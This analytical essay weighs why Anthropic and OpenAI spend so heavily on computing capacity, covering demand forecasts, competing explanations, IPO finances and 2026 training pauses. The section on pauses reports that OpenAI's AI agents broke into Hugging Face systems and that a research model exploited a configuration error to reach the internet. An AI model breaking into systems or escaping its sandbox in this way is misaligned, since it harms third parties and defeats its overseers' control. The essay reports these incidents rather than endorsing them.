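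This doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, because a cautious buyer should expect to run short more often than not. If Anthropic had bought only enough for the 10th percentile of demand, it would have had a 90% chance of needing more. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if an idle gigawatt costs nine times as much as a useful one earns. A ratio that high may be reasonable if idle capacity threatens the company's survival, but the ratio in the invented example is only 1.25.

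Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic should be able to survive the 10th percentile case. With the margins in his example, it could then buy 1.5 times the capacity that case required. If $20 billion was the 10th percentile, Anthropic would have bought enough capacity for $30 billion, still less than half of what it needed by the third quarter.

Buying too little also turned out to be partly reversible. Anthropic bought short-term capacity at a premium, and its operating loss that quarter was small compared with its cash. A month after OpenAI's memo, third-party forecasts put Anthropic at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, compared with the 3–4 GW that OpenAI had told its investors to expect. A company that has bought too much on fixed contracts can't correct the mistake as easily unless someone else wants the chips.

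### What other explanations predict

Belief in scaling is one of at least five competing explanations for the spending. For each explanation, the table gives a pattern to expect if it is true and a fact it doesn't explain well on its own.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Difficult fact |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that scaling leads to AGI | Spending runs ahead of revenue and grows fastest where belief is strongest | Google, OpenAI and Meta had similar growth despite different beliefs |
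| Customer demand | Spending follows sales | Anthropic spent over $10 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2023 |
| Fear of falling behind | Developers match rivals' spending despite their own doubts | SpaceX rented chips to its AI lab's rivals |
| A wealthy parent | Labs inside Google and Meta grow faster than start-ups | OpenAI and Anthropic probably grew at least as fast in 2025 |
| The need to attract capital | Public claims are bolder than private ones | OpenAI's founders made the case for more compute in private emails |

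Anthropic's early spending is the best evidence that belief in scaling drove investment, although its investors may have been betting only on a better commercial product. Customers became more important to investors later. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and over six times as much by mid-2026. Its operations generated only about $3.9 billion in cash during those six months, according to thezvi. Nearly all the rest of the increase must have come from investors, most of it while Anthropic's revenue was surging.

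The timing of the wider boom also fits customer demand. Researchers published scaling laws for language models in 2020, but as Epoch AI points out, Nvidia's AI sales jumped more than fourfold in 2023, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT showed that people would use such a product, and it put competitive pressure on other companies. It may also have persuaded more people that scaling worked, so the timing doesn't rule out that belief as a cause.

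Some companies spent heavily even though their leaders doubted that scaling would be enough. Meta kept scaling up while its chief AI scientist rejected the scaling hypothesis, and Google DeepMind did so while expecting to need further breakthroughs. Much of the demand for chips has little to do with AGI. Epoch AI suggests that some of the compute outside the five largest US developers ran recommendation systems or models for robotics and biology.

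Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expected scaling to be enough for AGI, while OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that AGI would take another breakthrough. If belief in scaling determined spending, Anthropic should have outspent OpenAI, but it spent less than half as much in 2025.

Most of that difference matches the difference in revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was spending about $24.4 billion a year on cloud computing and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, or about $1.20 of spending per dollar of revenue. Anthropic was spending about $12.7 billion a year against $9 billion in revenue, or about $1.40 per dollar. Although Anthropic had urged restraint, it was probably spending slightly more relative to its revenue.

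Amodei's criticism fits OpenAI's future commitments better. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put those commitments at $1.4 trillion in December 2025, about 70 times annualized revenue. Anthropic's commitments in November 2026 were about 13 times its revenue. The two totals may not be comparable, since Anthropic's comes from a prospectus and OpenAI's comes from press coverage that doesn't indicate how binding the contracts were.

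### Whether Anthropic's contracts depend on AGI

Anthropic's revenue forecast is one way to check how much its contracts depend on AGI. The company expects revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Reaching that from the third-quarter level requires growth of about 1.75x a year, far below the tenfold growth of earlier years.

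Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by 2030. That averages about $105–140 billion a year, depending on whether the period includes 2030. This is 54–71% of the revenue forecast for 2028, and Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. If it meets its forecast, it could pay for these contracts with a similar or somewhat larger share of its revenue, without the trillions of dollars that Amodei expects from AGI.

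The forecast of nearly $200 billion may be too high, and it depends on AI taking on far more work than it does now. Anthropic will probably also sign more contracts. Still, this is a bet that sales will roughly triple, and someone who rejects the scaling hypothesis could make it too.

Competition gives developers a separate reason to keep training, even if their next model would bring them no closer to AGI. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If customers keep moving to the newest models, a developer that stopped training would soon lose much of its business.

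### Statements made to investors

Both sides of the argument over compute had investors in their audience. Amodei called for restraint the same week the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public. OpenAI argued for buying more in a memo to shareholders. Each company was defending the amount it had already bought. Restraint could also help sell shares. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its stock.

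Forecasts of powerful AI can serve the same purpose. Quartz read Amodei's essay on the dangers of such AI partly as a "positioning statement". But a need for money alone can't explain the spending, because a company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to commit to hundreds of billions of dollars in payments it can't cancel. The contracts, more than the speeches, suggest that Anthropic expects to use the chips, but they don't show what it expects to use them for.

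Some investors also have their own reasons to support the spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock market listing. They include Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips or computing capacity. These suppliers can profit from Anthropic's expansion whether or not it leads to AGI, so their investments are weak evidence of what they believe.

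Critics think investors are accepting too much risk. The research firm New Constructs called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", according to Yeni Şafak. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would never arrive. Public investors bought anyway, at a price above the original range. Janice Quek of the research firm CFRA said the sale would test sentiment while many people feared a bubble, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

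### Pauses and calls for a slower pace in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The pauses followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

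The September pause followed another breach, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

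The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. GPT-6 Astra's training run could have taken at most roughly 15% of OpenAI's compute. If that share had stood idle the whole time, the idle chips would have cost about $500 million, or 1% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. The real cost could have been higher, since OpenAI also stopped other research work and reported significant delays.

OpenAI said it paused because its models had become too capable for its security. That isn't evidence that it had lost faith in scaling, since a company that expects each larger model to be more powerful has more reason to stop when its controls fail. The pauses are some evidence against the idea that fear of falling behind overrides everything else, because OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals could keep training. Better controls may even increase demand for chips. OpenAI estimated that its new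 monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered.

Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with its spending. In September, Amodei called for the industry to develop powerful models more slowly, while his company was preparing to go public with about $900 billion in commitments. An earlier draft of its prospectus had put the commitments at $518 billion, though the two totals may not count the same contracts. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb had already criticized a similar sequence in June, arguing that going public assumed that development would never stop. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public on 1 June, and three days later its research institute recommended preserving "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

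Anthropic says a slowdown must include its competitors. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators into its offices without waiting for others to do the same, but it won't slow down alone. The company warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals. In February, Amodei had acknowledged the conflict between safety and commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

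A company can also want both more chips and slower progress, because it can use the chips to serve customers, and Anthropic says it doesn't have enough chips for its customers. But serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so slower training could free a lot of its existing capacity for them. In one sample week in July, work that Anthropic counted as safety used only 6% of its compute for AI research and development, according to The Indian Express.

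In the capacity model, a real chance of an industry-wide slowdown lowers p for any chips a developer intends to use for training. If a slowdown happened, Anthropic would still owe most of its payments. By signing contracts with few ways out, it has acted as if it expects either no such slowdown or enough customers to fill the capacity. But it signed many of these contracts before Amodei's call in September, so those contracts aren't evidence of whether he expected the industry to follow it.

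OpenAI's decision to postpone its own stock market listing is similarly ambiguous. Business Today reports that Altman said the company was delaying it to address safety concerns, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.
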